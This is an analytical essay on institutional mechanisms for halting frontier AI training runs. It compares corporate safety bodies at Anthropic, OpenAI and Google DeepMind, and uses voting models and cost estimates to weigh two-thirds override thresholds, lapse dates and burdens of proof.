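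The argument for an override is that trustees can be wrong too, and that they choose their own successors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make this case. They warn that people appointed to guard a company's mission may hurt both investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories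 it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried makes a similar argument about OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after he was fired, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees with no formal vote had reversed the board's decision. This was not a failed attempt to halt a model, since an independent review found, according to Stokel-Walker, that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety.

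Fried thinks that Anthropic's override, which he calls a kill switch, would make trustees back down before investors had to use it, and that it might also give the trustees' opponents an orderly alternative to a mass resignation. He accepts that the override is untested. The evidence is thin, since Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind. In both cases that went wrong, the guardians lost even though no one had a formal power to override them, which suggests that a body without enough support inside the company is weak whatever its legal powers.

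The record also contains little evidence about sudden halts. If trustees stopped a training run by mistake, the run could lose months of its value before stockholders of a public company received notice of a meeting and voted. The override therefore protects investors less well against one mistaken halt than against years of bad decisions.

### The people who pay for a halt

The argument against a stockholder override is that stockholders have money at stake. If a halt costs Anthropic $10 billion in sales, its stockholders bear that loss, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to people who own no shares. A stockholder could agree that a model is dangerous and still do better financially by voting to restart it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for creating the Trust, saying that ordinary corporate rules push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests even when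 a decision endangers the public.

AI Lab Watch adds that the override could weaken the Trust even if stockholders never vote to use it. If trustees expect to lose their powers after angering stockholders, they may never elect a director who would stop a profitable model. Fried describes the same pressure as an advantage, because he is more worried about reckless trustees than timid ones.

A high threshold helps only if some voters would not lose money in a halt. With an 85 percent threshold, a group with 16 percent of the vote can protect the Trust, but if every voter holds the company's stock, that group has to vote against its own financial interest. A better design would keep the override but give it to people with no stake in the developer, such as an independent panel.

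AI Lab Watch accepts that some other group may need power over the Trust. Its main objection is to secrecy, which is hard to defend because publishing the trust agreement and the current thresholds would reveal little to competitors and would let the public see how many votes protect the Trust.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI comes closer to having an official with a veto. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

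The committee is a named body whose power comes from an agreement with a public official, so OpenAI presumably cannot drop that power as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Fried suspects that OpenAI might still ask to change the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

The committee's explicit power covers releases, not training or use inside the company. OpenAI addresses development separately in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, it promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, so OpenAI too can weaken its promises in response to competition.

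In ordinary cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The framework also allows the board to reverse management's decisions. Either the committee or the board could therefore block a release that Altman approved.

The committee's own decisions fit the template less easily, because no two-thirds vote can override them. The committee is part of the foundation, whose board could probably overrule it indirectly by changing the committee's members. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the board of the business, according to Gioino. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

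OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce that conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the business's board. Both would be better placed than the other directors to defend an expensive halt. But if most of the foundation's directors wanted the model released, two people could not protect the committee for long. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the foundation's board to replace a committee member during a halt would protect the committee better, particularly if directors of the business could not vote.

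### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its safety bodies answer to the same management as its researchers. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets warning levels for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one, the 2025 version calls for a response plan, reviewed and approved by internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. The council could delay a release by withholding approval, but senior management could overrule or reorganize the council.

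Neither Google nor its parent company, Alphabet, has an outside trust or foundation that chooses directors. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its shareholder votes. If Google DeepMind's council stopped a training run, the other shareholders could neither force a restart nor protect the halt against the founders' wishes.

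## Does a two-thirds threshold slow harmful stops?

A two-thirds override makes unjustified halts shorter than they would be with no override, but longer than with a majority override. How soon the panel votes can affect the length of a halt more than the threshold does.

### Having an override, and how high to set it

Without an override, a harmless training run stays stopped until the official lifts the order or it expires. An override gives the developer another way to restart the run. Raising the threshold from five votes out of nine to six makes an override harder to get, whether the halt was mistaken or justified.

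An override might also discourage the official from ordering a bad halt. This works only if the official expects a reversal and minds it. Governor Healey of Massachusetts had little reason to expect her 2025 budget vetoes to survive, but she issued all 15. A politician can gain from a veto that fails, because voters see who tried to save money. A safety official could also gain, by looking wise if the panel restarts the run and the model later causes harm. If nothing goes wrong, few people will remember the order. An official would mind a reversal more if they needed the panel to trust their next order.

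### Nine members who are right 70 percent of the time

A simple model gives a rough estimate of these effects. Nine panel members each study the evidence alone and reach the right conclusion with probability 0.7, whether or not the halt is justified. Nobody abstains.

If the halt is unjustified, each member votes to lift it with probability 0.7. The probability that exactly *k* members do so is

C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ,

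where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Under majority rule, the halt stays in place if four or fewer members vote to lift it. The probabilities for zero, one, two, three and four votes add up to

0.00002 + 0.00041 + 0.00386 + 0.02100 + 0.07351 = 0.0988, or 9.9 percent.

Under a two-thirds rule, five votes are not enough either. The probability of exactly five is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ = 0.1715, which brings the total probability of falling short to 0.2703.

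If the halt is justified, each member mistakenly votes to lift it with probability 0.3. The chance that at least five members make this mistake is

0.07351 + 0.02100 + 0.00386 + 0.00041 + 0.00002 = 0.0988,

so a majority panel wrongly lifts 9.9 percent of justified halts. A two-thirds panel needs at least six mistaken votes. That removes the 0.07351 for exactly five and leaves 0.0253, or 2.5 percent.

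| Votes needed to lift a halt | Unjustified halts that stay | Justified halts wrongly lifted | Best rule if a wrongful lifting costs this many times as much as leaving an unjustified halt in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 6 of 9 (two-thirds) | 27.0% | 2.5% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 7 of 9 (three-quarters) | 53.7% | 0.4% | 12.7 to 69 |
| 8 of 9 | 80.4% | 0.04% | 69 to 377 |
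| 9 of 9 | 96.0% | 0.002% | 377 to 2,050 |
| No override | 100% | 0% | Over 2,050 |

A panel that needs a two-thirds vote to lift a halt leaves nearly three times as many unjustified halts in place as a majority panel, but it lifts only about a quarter as many justified ones. It also deters unjustified halts less, because an official who orders one faces a 73 percent chance of reversal, compared with 90 percent under a majority panel.

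### When the higher threshold is worth it

The last column of the table assumes that half of all halts are justified. Let *U* be the cost of leaving an unjustified halt in place and *W* the cost of a wrongful lifting. The average cost per halt is then

½ × (0.0988*U* + 0.0988*W*) under a majority rule, and

½ × (0.2703*U* + 0.0253*W*) under a two-thirds rule.

A two-thirds threshold leads to a smaller loss when 0.0735*W* is greater than 0.1715*U*, or when *W* is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times *U*.

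The fraction 7/3 comes from the accuracy of individual members, who are each right seven times for every three times they are wrong. The two rules give different results only when exactly five members vote to lift the halt. Four of those votes cancel against the four votes to keep it, which leaves one vote and odds of 7 to 3 that the halt is unjustified. If the vote is six to three, three votes are left, and the odds rise to (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1.

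Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general rule for committees that accept or reject projects. A committee should accept a project on a given number of votes only if that number is more than β times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. For a panel that lifts halts, β is the cost ratio *W*/*U* multiplied by the ratio of justified to unjustified halts. If β is 1 and members are equally prone to both errors, a majority is the best threshold.

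The official's record therefore matters as much as the stakes. If four in five halts are justified, a two-thirds threshold is better than a majority whenever lifting a justified halt does more than 0.58 times as much harm as leaving an unjustified one in place. If only one in five is justified, lifting a justified halt has to do more than 9.3 times as much harm for two-thirds to be better. Hamilton's defense of the veto in Federalist 73 depended on a similar judgment about how often presidents would be right.

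Even a fairly high threshold is usually better than no override. If half of halts are justified, a two-thirds panel reduces total harm compared with having no override, unless wrongly lifting a halt does at least about 29 times as much harm as an unjustified halt. Somebody who believes that one mistaken restart could kill millions of people might still prefer no override, and on that belief they would be right, because the harm would exceed that ratio.

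### Larger panels and more cautious ones

Under these assumptions, the panel needs a fixed lead in votes rather than a fixed share of them. Suppose β is 5. A lead of one vote gives odds of only 2.3 to 1, which is too weak, but a lead of three gives 12.7 to 1, which is enough. The best rule is therefore six to three on a panel of nine, and twelve to nine, or 57 percent, on a panel of 21. A two-thirds rule on the larger panel would require fourteen votes to seven, which is best only if β is above 69. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz prove that when members make both errors equally often, the best threshold moves closer to a majority as the committee grows. Two-thirds may therefore suit a small technical panel but be too high for a large one.

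The best threshold is also lower when members judge more accurately. If β is 3, two-thirds is best when members are right 70 percent of the time, but a simple majority is best when they are right 80 percent of the time, because a one-vote lead then gives odds of 4 to 1.

Members may also lean toward one error. If security agencies appointed the whole panel, for example, each member might vote to keep 90 percent of justified halts but also half of unjustified ones. Under a two-thirds rule, this panel would lift fewer than one justified halt in 10,000, but it would leave 75 percent of unjustified halts in place. If β were 5, the best rule for this panel would require only four of nine votes to lift a halt, less than a majority. Whoever writes the law should therefore choose the threshold and the method of appointment together, because a high threshold makes a panel that already favors halts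 even less likely to lift them.

### Members who rely on the same evidence

If nine people read the same faulty test report, their judgments are not independent. In the extreme case, all nine follow the report. If it is right 70 percent of the time, the panel makes each kind of error 30 percent of the time, whatever the threshold.

In an intermediate case, the members all follow one report half the time and judge independently the other half. A majority rule would then leave 19.9 percent of unjustified halts in place and lift 19.9 percent of justified ones. A two-thirds rule would leave 28.5 percent of unjustified halts in place and lift 16.3 percent of justified ones. The cut-off is still 7/3, because the shared mistakes are the same under both rules. But the choice of threshold changes fewer outcomes, and a second, separate test of the model would help more than requiring a sixth vote.

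If the model were half-trained, the panel would probably see only a few tests, run by the developer or the official, so a unanimous vote might only mean that everyone trusted the same result.

### Members who vote strategically

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that sensible jurors may vote against their own reading of the evidence. A juror should consider the case in which their vote changes the result. If conviction requires unanimity, this happens only when all the others have voted to convict, which is itself strong evidence of guilt. A juror with mild doubts may therefore vote to convict. If enough jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a lower threshold would.

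On a nine-member panel with a two-thirds rule, one member's vote decides the outcome only if five of the other eight vote to lift the halt and three vote to keep it. Suppose that member's own evidence supports the halt. If the others voted according to their own evidence, the evidence is five to four for lifting. If half of halts are justified, the odds are then 7 to 3 that this one is unjustified. A member who thinks lifting a justified halt is twice as bad as keeping an unjustified one should therefore vote to lift, against their own evidence. A member who thinks it is five times as bad should vote to keep the halt.

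Members have a reason to vote honestly when the threshold suits the harm that a wrong decision would do, but if it is too high, they have a reason to compensate by voting to lift despite their doubts. Under a nine-vote rule, a doubtful member would be decisive only after eight colleagues had voted to lift, and the odds against the halt would then be 377 to 1. That member would probably vote to lift too, and so might every other doubtful member. Sah and Stiglitz leave this problem out of their model, in which members either follow their evidence or vote against it, but never ignore it.

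Real jurors seem less dangerous than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found some strategic voting in the laboratory, but the juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* also defends the traditional view, using a model that allows for mistrials and discussion before the vote. A high threshold therefore probably protects justified halts, though perhaps less than the binomial figures suggest.

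The threshold may also matter less if members can talk before they vote. Gerardi and Yariv show in *Deliberative voting* that when jurors can do so, every rule except unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. Austen-Smith and Feddersen explain why in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*. Members can share what they know and then all vote the same way. If eight of nine members are going to vote to lift a halt, the ninth cannot change the result, whether the panel needs five, six or eight votes.

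This result shows only that a majority panel and a two-thirds panel could reach the same decisions, and it depends on members being willing to go along with the group after discussion. On an AI panel, some members might lack clearance to see the evidence, and others might distrust colleagues with ties to the developer. Their votes could then stay divided, and the threshold would decide the outcome.

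### Several people who can order a halt

Giving more people the power to pause training leads to more false alarms. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group whose members can each act alone will act whenever its most mistaken member decides to, even if everybody means well. For example, many Australian landowners could have released wild rabbits in 1859. One did, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

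If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose five people or bodies can each halt a training run: a commerce secretary, a homeland security official, a state regulator, the developer's chief executive and its safety committee. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm about a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. With ten holders of this power, it would be 40 percent.

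Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when any member of a group can block an action. Their example is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has an absolute veto over most resolutions. National interests explain some of those vetoes, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would help.

An override reduces the damage from having too many veto holders, although the training run still stops while the nine-member panel decides. If the panel reviews each false alarm separately, the chance that at least one stands falls from 22.6 percent to 6.6 percent under a two-thirds rule, and to 2.4 percent under a majority rule.

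Holders could also restrain themselves. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one of their examples, a person who is the only possible actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value of acting is above zero. With four possible actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. An official could follow this advice without talking to the others, but would need to know roughly how many there were.

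The objection is that the lone actor is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Having several holders also makes it more likely that somebody stops a dangerous run. If each of five holders independently has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single holder.

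### What a halt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical US data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or about $23 million a day for the whole site. The yearly total could be from $7 billion to $13 billion, depending on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the construction cost at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. Turning the chips off during a halt therefore saves very little.

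Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX provides a market price for comparison. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

| Length of halt | Idle one-gigawatt data center | Range for the data center | Anthropic's payments to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $233 million | $190–360 million | $410 million |
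| 45 days | $1.05 billion | $0.9–1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 90 days | $2.1 billion | $1.7–3.2 billion | $3.7 billion |

Either company can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day halt, it would presumably still owe the full $3.7 billion.

An order that stopped all of a company's computing would cost much more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. These figures are upper limits for an order against one model, because they include the cost of serving customers.

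These cost estimates may also be much too high, because the developer can use the chips for something else during a halt. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's, so most research could continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest enforcing a temporary pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving users. If a developer recovered four-fifths of the cost by using the chips for other work, a 45-day halt of a run that filled the data center would waste about $210 million instead of $1.05 billion.

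Redirecting the chips does not make up for the delay to the model. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If a developer shelves a model for 90 days, the model would therefore come out about 3.5 points further behind the best one. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, so idle chips may also cost much more in the next generation of runs.

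### A quick vote against an easy one

Suppose an unjustified halt would lapse on day 45, as a provisional order does under the FRONTIER Act, and the nine-member panel votes once before then. The table gives the average length of the halt and the cost of leaving the data center idle.

| Date of the vote | Majority override | Two-thirds override |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 13.5 days, $313 million | 19.5 days, $453 million |
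| Day 30 | 31.5 days, $733 million | 34.1 days, $793 million |
| No vote before the lapse | 45 days, $1.05 billion | 45 days, $1.05 billion |

If the panel votes on day 10, requiring two-thirds instead of a majority adds six days on average. Moving a two-thirds vote from day 10 to day 30 adds more than fourteen days. A developer would do better with a two-thirds vote on day 10 than with a majority vote on day 30.

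But a hurried panel may make worse decisions. Suppose members are right 60 percent of the time if they vote on day 10 and 70 percent of the time if they wait until day 30. Under a two-thirds rule, the early vote would still shorten the average unjustified halt from 34 days to 28, but it would raise the share of justified halts wrongly lifted from 2.5 percent to 9.9 percent. If wrongly lifting a halt could do serious harm, the extra twenty days would be worth the money.

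The 7/3 rule can also be expressed in dollars. Keeping an unjustified halt in place from day 10 to day 45 would waste another $815 million. If half of halts are justified, two-thirds is the best threshold when lifting a justified halt would do between $1.9 billion and $10.4 billion of damage on average. A 10 percent chance of a $30 billion disaster, which is $3 billion in expected damage, falls within that range. If the developer recovers four-fifths of the cost by using its chips elsewhere, the range falls to between $380 million and $2.1 billion. A law that lets a developer redirect its chips therefore makes a high threshold easier to justify.

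These ranges leave out what the public loses when a useful model arrives late and what the developer loses to rivals. Counting these losses would increase the estimated harm from an unjustified halt and favor a lower threshold.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who orders the stop | Votes needed to undo it | If nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential veto | President | Two-thirds of each chamber | The bill dies | Congress has overridden 112 of 1,533 regular vetoes |
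| Massachusetts budget vetoes, 2025 | Governor | Two-thirds of each chamber | The cut stands | Legislators overrode 15 of 15 |
| US border emergency, 2019 | President | Two-thirds of each chamber, after a veto | The emergency continues if the president wants it to | Survived two majority votes |
| US consumer finance rules | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Two-thirds of the Council's members | The rule stands | The Council has never voted on one |
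| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of members voting | Three-quarters of members voting | The pause continues | In force since the 1985–86 season |
| Order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce secretary | No vote available | The order stands | Ended by negotiation after 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce secretary | No vote available | The order lapses by day 45 | Not law |

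The same threshold produced very different results in Congress and in Massachusetts. The binomial model cannot explain the difference, because it assumes that members share a goal and differ only in how they read the evidence. Massachusetts legislators were defending their own budget, and some governments oppose whaling on principle. When members want different things, the veto pivot predicts the outcome better than the members' accuracy does.

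The table also doesn't show whether the stops were harmful, because nobody has a reliable count of harmful stops. Only the Fable order allows a direct comparison with rival products, and that comparison suggests the halt lasted too long.

### How a training run differs from a bill

When a president vetoes a bill, majorities in both chambers have already judged it worth passing. In the nine-member model, majority approval raises the odds that a proposal is good from even to 9 to 1, though the veto is then evidence against it. The only support for a training run is the decision of a developer who expects to profit. This gives the panel a reason to demand more support for restarting a run than a legislature needs for an override. But a bill changes the law for everybody, while the developer was free to start the run without permission. People who care most about that freedom will want the official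 to win a vote before stopping a run.

Legislators and their constituents can read a vetoed bill, but a dispute about a training run may depend on test results that are secret because they reveal a company's methods or show how to build a weapon. If secrecy lowers each member's accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, the share of unjustified halts that a two-thirds panel leaves in place rises from 27 to 52 percent.

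Even with full access, the members might not judge accurately. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that catastrophic AI failure is much harder to assess than an air crash because there is no long record of known faults. They also argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for. A panel could apply their preferred limit on computation very accurately, but it would be checking the size of the run rather than its danger.

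Unlike a vetoed bill, a halted training run falls behind as rivals keep training. Some rivals may be in countries the order doesn't bind, much as Norway could resume whaling after opting out of the moratorium. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what worked for the leaders can reproduce their results at a fraction of the original cost, so even a short halt might let a follower catch up. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are active, as in a race for a patent.

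Lifland and colleagues give a reason to worry less about foreign rivals. If the US slowed all its developers, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy through distillation and less advanced methods to steal. This effect would not help a developer halted alone, because its American rivals could carry on, so the argument supports a general slowdown better than a power to stop one run.

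Some harms from a restarted run, such as the theft of the model, also cannot be undone. If wrongly lifting a halt would do 100 times as much harm as an unjustified halt, and half of halts are justified, the best threshold on the panel of nine is eight votes. But officials who know this may order halts on weak evidence. If only one halt in a hundred were justified, β would be about 1 at the same ratio of harms, and a majority would be enough.

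### Making a halt harder to order

Requiring more agreement to order a halt can prevent mistaken halts, while an override can only shorten them. If a pause power has five holders, the law could require any two of them to agree. With the same figures as before, this lowers the chance of a false halt from 22.6 percent to 2.3 percent, while the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls only from 99.8 to 96.9 percent. That 2.3 percent is also below the 6.6 percent chance of a lasting false halt under a two-thirds override, and the developer does not sit idle waiting for an override.

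These numbers assume that the holders judge independently. If all five rely on one agency's report, the second signature adds no real check. If the law names only two holders and requires both to sign, and each has a 70 percent chance of spotting a danger, they will stop only 49 percent of dangerous runs. A second signature works best when several people could provide it and at least one of them is always available.

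Sah and Stiglitz's comparison of organizations gives a rough guide to when a halt should require more than one signature. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one unit approves it, while in a hierarchy every level must approve. The polyarchy does relatively better when most proposals are good, and the hierarchy when most are bad. So one signature should be enough if officials usually propose halts for sound reasons, but the law should require more if most proposed halts are false alarms.

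### A date on which the halt lapses

Suppose every halt ends after ten days unless the panel votes to extend it. Supporters of the halt, rather than its opponents, then have to gather the votes. If extension takes five of nine votes and everybody votes, 9.9 percent of unjustified halts continue and 9.9 percent of justified ones end, the same as under a majority override. If it takes six votes, 2.5 percent of unjustified halts continue and 27.0 percent of justified ones end, the reverse of the rates under a two-thirds override.

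The difference between requiring votes to lift a halt (an override) and requiring votes to continue it (an extension) is largest when a supermajority rule applies or members fail to vote. On a panel of nine with three members absent, a developer who needs six votes for an override must win every member present. If the official needs six votes for an extension instead, one doubtful member can end the halt. Lawmakers should choose an override if they fear dangerous models more than lost time, and an extension if they fear lost time more.

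Requiring a simple majority to extend a halt seems a reasonable compromise for the first vote, because it forces somebody to examine the order early without favoring either side much. A two-thirds rule could then protect halts that a majority has confirmed, at least until new evidence arrives.

### Who has to prove the case

The effect of a two-thirds threshold depends on the burden of proof, which sets how sure each member should be before voting to lift a halt. Suppose the law tells members to vote for lifting unless the official has clearly shown a danger. Each member might then vote to lift 85 percent of unjustified halts, up from 70 percent, but also 50 percent of justified ones, up from 30 percent. A panel that needs two-thirds to lift a halt would leave 3.4 percent of unjustified halts in place and lift 25 percent of justified ones. This burden of proof would more than offset the caution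 that the high threshold was meant to provide.

A law could combine a high threshold with a light burden on the official during an emergency, when nobody has had time to run careful tests, and a heavier one at each renewal. Lifland and colleagues warn that rules based on risk assessments are vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because the assessments are subjective. Requiring the official to name the test the model failed and the result that would end the halt would leave less room for abuse.

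The rules could also require the official to hand over the evidence on the first day and give every panel member secure access to it. If that raised each member's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, a two-thirds panel would leave 8.6 percent of unjustified halts in place instead of 27.0 percent, and would wrongly lift 0.3 percent of justified ones instead of 2.5 percent. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.
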